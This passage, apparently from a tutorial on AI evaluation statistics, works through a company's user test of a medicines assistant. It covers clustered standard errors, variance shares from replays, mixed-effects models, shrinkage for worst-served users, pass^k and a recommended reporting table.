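The formula gives the most precise estimate of the overall average, but a company that wants to find badly served individuals needs more sessions with each one. With six sessions each, a user for whom the assistant fails 30% of the time has a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of having no failures, while a user with a 2% failure rate has an 11% chance of having at least one. If the company ran 20 sessions with each user and flagged anyone with three or more failures, it would flag about 96% of users like the first and fewer than 1% of users like the second. *Optimal allocation for equal probability two-stage design* (Molefe, 2022) develops other allocations for surveys that need good estimates for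 each small area as well as for the whole population.

The formula also assumes that how much people use the assistant is unrelated to how well it serves them. If it serves heavy users better, the best design changes. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2021) compares designs for this situation.

### Three sources of spread

The company runs six sessions with each of its 100 users, and 30 of the 600 sessions fail. The assistant never fails with 83 users. It fails once with eight users, twice with six, three times with two, and four times with one.

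A failure might come from a lasting difference between users, something about that user's session, or the AI system's own randomness. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) divides variation in real use into "user entropy" and "model stochasticity". User entropy covers both differences between people and changes within one person, so a tester who wants to separate the two has to divide it further.

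Replaying a session's user messages isolates the system's randomness, because the user and the session stay the same. The company sends the messages from each failed session to the assistant ten more times, and 186 of the 300 replays fail. The company can then compare three chances of a second failure.

| After one failure, the company looks at | Chance of another failure |
|---|---|
| The same messages, sent again | 62% (186 of 300) |
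| The same user's other sessions | 24% (36 of 150) |
| A different user's session | about 5% |

Each chance converts to a share of the variance:

share = (chance of another failure − overall failure rate) ÷ (1 − overall failure rate)

For the same user's other sessions, the calculation gives (0.24 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 0.2, which is the ICC. For replays it gives 0.6, the share of the variance that comes from users and their sessions together. So 20% of the variance is between users, 40% is between sessions with the same user, and 40% is the system's randomness. The calculation uses only the overall failure rate and how often failures recur in the same user's other sessions and in replays, so the company doesn't have to replay the 570 successful sessions.

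Automatically retrying once would fix 38% of failed sessions, if the company can detect a failure when it happens. If a language model judges the sessions, any inconsistency in its scoring will also look like randomness in the assistant.

Replays are straightforward only for the first message. Once the assistant gives a different answer, the user's recorded reply may no longer make sense. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues sent each person's opening message to all four models and recorded the person's preference before the conversations diverged. A company can test a later turn by keeping the recorded conversation up to that point, including the assistant's original answers, and regenerating only the next answer. But a replay can't show whether a person would have misread an answer a second time.

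The test should use the same temperature that real users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to remove randomness. At a temperature of zero, a true-or-false question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it answers correctly 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature raises the average score from 67% to 75%, although the model is no better.

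Averaging over replays is a better way to reduce the noise, but it wouldn't help the company much. Replaying all 600 sessions until each has ten results would reduce the standard error only from 1.26 to 1.14 points, because replays don't add users.

### Clustered errors

A tester who treats the 600 sessions as independent will calculate a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 600), or 0.89 points. This is too small, because sessions with the same user tend to have similar results. The design effect, a correction from survey research, shows how much information the clustering costs:

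design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The design effect here is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 600 sessions give as much information about the average as 300 independent ones. The correct standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300), or 1.26 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 7.5%, instead of the 3.3% to 6.7% that 600 independent sessions would give. When everyone has the same number of sessions, the company can get the same standard error by calculating each user's failure rate, taking the standard deviation of the 100 rates (12.6 points), and dividing by √100.

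Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* distinguished a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is less certain because the estimate depends on which questions the testers chose. Likewise, differences between users add uncertainty to a claim about all the company's users, but not to a claim about only these 100 people. The company wants to make the broader claim, so it needs the correction.

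Miller gives a general formula for *clustered standard errors*, which also works when clusters differ in size, and recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions refer to the same passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026) introduces a program for these calculations and uses it to re-analyse a public comparison of several models, where a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

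Official guidance is less specific. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI evaluators, tells testers to choose numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against cost. It covers automated tests of models but not how to interpret the results.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. It notes that with only 11 to 20 clusters, a significance test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8–12% of the time. A company with ten personas can't fix this by running each one a thousand times, because the extra runs don't add clusters.

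If all users do the same tasks, the tasks form clusters as well. If the company had given everyone the same six tasks, and differences between tasks made up just 3% of the variance, the standard error would be about 2.0 points instead of 1.26, because six tasks are a small sample of everything people might ask. With 300 tasks, the increase would be negligible. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), in which up to 2,700 simulated biographies answered each of 116 survey questions, accounts for both kinds of clustering at once. The large effects survived this stricter analysis, but several small effects of race and age did not.

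Clustering helps when comparing two versions of the assistant, because the same users can try both. If users who do badly with one version do equally badly with the other, differences between users cancel out. The standard error of the difference between versions would then be about 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 if a separate group of 100 users tried each version.

### Modelling users and states

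Of the 30 failures, 12 occurred in the 400 rested sessions (3%) and 18 in the 200 tired ones (9%). To analyse users and states together, the company needs a model designed for pass/fail results. A *mixed-effects logistic model* works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, so that its predictions always stay between 0 and 100%:

log-odds of failure = baseline + effect of tiredness + user effect

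In the model, tiredness has the same effect on everyone. The user effects follow a bell curve, and the model estimates its width. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same kind of model in defence testing, where it can account for day-to-day differences in a system's performance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a single model with random effects can reproduce Miller's formulas for comparing two AI models and extend them to larger comparisons.

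Suppose the fitted baseline is −4.95, tiredness adds 1.47, and the user effects have a standard deviation of 1.9. The model then predicts these failure rates:

| User | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 0.7% | 3% |
| One standard deviation worse | 4.5% | 17% |
| Two standard deviations worse | 24% | 58% |
| Average over all users | 3% | 9% |

The typical user's rates are far below the averages because a few users account for most of the failures. Tiredness adds about 2 percentage points to the failure rate for the typical user and 34 for someone two standard deviations worse. These figures are predictions from the model, which assumes that tiredness multiplies everyone's odds of failure by the same amount. Another term could let the effect of tiredness vary by user, but 30 failures are far too few to estimate it.

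NIST used this type of model on results from 22 language models, with test questions in place of users. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about formal logic. Despite the similar averages, results on the table problems varied more from question to question than results on the logic problems, and varied less when a model answered the same question again.

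### Finding the worst-served tenth

The ten users with the most failures had 23 in 60 sessions, a rate of 38%. But with only six sessions each, some users will have high failure rates by chance. If the assistant had the same 5% chance of failing in every session, the worst ten of 100 users would still have a failure rate of about 22%.

Chance also inflates the overall spread. The users' raw failure rates have a variance of 0.0160. Within-person variance contributes 0.038 ÷ 6 = 0.0063 of this. Subtracting it leaves 0.0097, so users' true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 9.8 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for the raw rates.

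*Shrinkage* corrects the individual rates by moving each one towards the average:

estimate = overall rate + reliability × (user's raw rate − overall rate)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.6 for six sessions and an ICC of 0.2.

| Failures in six sessions | Users | Raw failure rate | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 8 | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 22% |
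| 3 | 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 | 67% | 42% |

After shrinkage, the estimated failure rates of the worst ten users average 25%. If the company invited them back for ten more sessions each, it should expect about 25 failures in those 100 sessions, not 38. The 83 users without a failure get an estimate of 2%, since six successes don't prove that the assistant never fails them.

Shrinkage gives the best guess for each person, but it makes the group look more uniform than it is. The shrunken rates have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, compared with the true 9.8, because some badly served users were lucky and are among the 83. To estimate the failure rate in the worst-served tenth of all users, the company has to assume a shape for the whole distribution.

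The results, an average failure rate of 5% and an ICC of 0.2, fit two different distributions of failure rates across users. In the first, the rates follow a smooth curve (a beta distribution), with most users near zero and a long tail. The worst-served tenth of users has a failure rate of about 30%. In the second, the assistant fails about a fifth of users 24% of the time and never fails the rest, so the worst-served tenth has a rate of 24%.

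The ICC is also uncertain. Without the one user who had four failures, it would be 0.15, and the lower estimate for the worst-served tenth would fall from 24% to 19%.

### The chance of many successes in a row

The chance that the assistant works every time for someone who relies on it depends on how failures are spread across users.

| Sessions in a row without a failure | If all users have a 5% failure rate | Smooth curve | Two groups |
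|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| 20 | 36% | 68% | 79% |

In the test, 83% of users had six successes. The company needs the other evidence on spread to rule out that everyone faces the same risk. It can't choose between the smooth curve and the two groups, which give nearly the same result for six sessions but differ by 11 percentage points for 20. Both also assume that each user's failures are scattered at random. If failures come in bad spells, more users will get through 20 sessions without any.

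Testers of AI agents often use a similar measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. Agarwal and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs is all successes, so its pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and its runs were independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts would be 17% (0.8⁸).

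The formula is correct on average over many tasks or many repeats of the experiment, but a single set of ten runs gives a very noisy estimate. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but repeated runs of one task don't show how the agent would do with eight different users. In the medicine company's test, averaging the formula's results over all 100 users gives an 88% chance that one user has three successes in a row.

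*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes. The same sorting works for users and would have separated systems A and B in the earlier example of three assistants with equal failure rates.

### What published evaluations report

Few evaluations report both variation between users and variation between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, concentrate on runs. They propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability and tested 15 models on two benchmarks, where large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One measure, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of

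(2 × success rate − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With few runs, the score overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0 with five runs per task, because its successes and failures would often split unevenly by chance. The twelve measures include testing the agent with reworded instructions, but none varies who the user is.

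*GAUGE* (2026) tests customer-service agents with six types of persona that differ in cooperativeness, patience and assertiveness. It found that testing with a single cooperative user hides failures. The average task score was 0.38 for both anxious and sceptical personas, but their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. A company that reported only satisfaction might conclude that the agent serves one group better, even though it completes both groups' tasks equally well.

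Seshadri and colleagues report on both, in separate experiments. In the one with simulated customers, they ran all 115 shopping tasks three times per simulator, and success rates had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points between runs. The nine-point gap between two of the simulators is therefore probably not due to chance, although three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

The comparison between groups of real people used generalised estimating equations, which are designed for repeated results from the same person. The gap of 11.2 points between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English was statistically significant. A rough check supports this, since with about 120 and 102 participants, four tasks each and an ICC of 0.2, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.2 points, compared with 3.3 if every task were independent. Because each person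 did four tasks, the same data could also show how much individuals differ within each group.

*Setoka* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models with five memory systems on ten synthetic users, so the worst-served tenth is one user. Memora had the same number of users.

### The verdict

The company compares its results with the limits it set before the test.

| Claim | Limit | Result | Verdict |
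|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | At most 8% of sessions fail | 5% (95% interval 2.5–7.5%) | Met |
| Worst-served people | At most 15% of sessions fail for the worst-served tenth of users | 24–30%, depending on the model | Not met |
| Worst moments | At most 10% of tired sessions fail | 9% (95% interval 5–13%) | Undecided |
| One person over many uses | At least 75% of users have 20 sessions without a failure | 68–79%, depending on the model | Undecided |

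The company can claim good average quality, but it can't claim that the assistant serves everyone well. Even without the user who had four failures, the estimate is 19%, which is above the limit of 15%. The company's next step is to invite the ten users with the most failures back for ten more sessions each, which costs only $1,000 because it has already recruited them. If the failures continue, it can look for what these users have in common.

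More testing is a poor way to settle the claim about tired users. If the true failure rate is 9%, the company would need about 3,800 tired sessions, with two per user, to show that the rate is below 10%. Improving the assistant's answers for tired users and testing again would probably be cheaper. For the fourth claim, the company needs longer records of some users, because no analysis of six sessions can show what happens in the next 14.

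The company should report these results separately instead of combining them into one score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends this. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score but leave safety out of it, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a good average. The report should therefore list serious failures in their own entry, however rare they are.

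| What to report | Entry for the medicines assistant |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Version tested, temperature as in normal use, no memory |
| Claims and limits | The four above, with the date the company set them |
| Users | 100 real people, in their real proportions |
| Occasions | Six sessions each, two of them when tired |
| Tasks | Drawn at random from a bank of 300 |
| Definition of failure | Anything on the pharmacist's checklist omitted or misstated |
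| Average failure rate | 5%, with a clustered standard error of 1.26 points (600 sessions, 100 users) |
| Sources of variance | 20% between users, 40% within users, 40% from the system |
| Spread of users' true failure rates | Standard deviation of 9.8 points |
| Worst-served tenth | 24–30%, with the assumptions behind both figures |
| Results by state | 3% rested, 9% tired |
| Repeated success | 83% of users had six successes; an estimated 68–79% would have 20 |
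| Recurring and serious failures | Each one described, with its severity and how often it failed again on replay |
| Claims the test can't support | Reliability over a year, and any state other than rested or tired |
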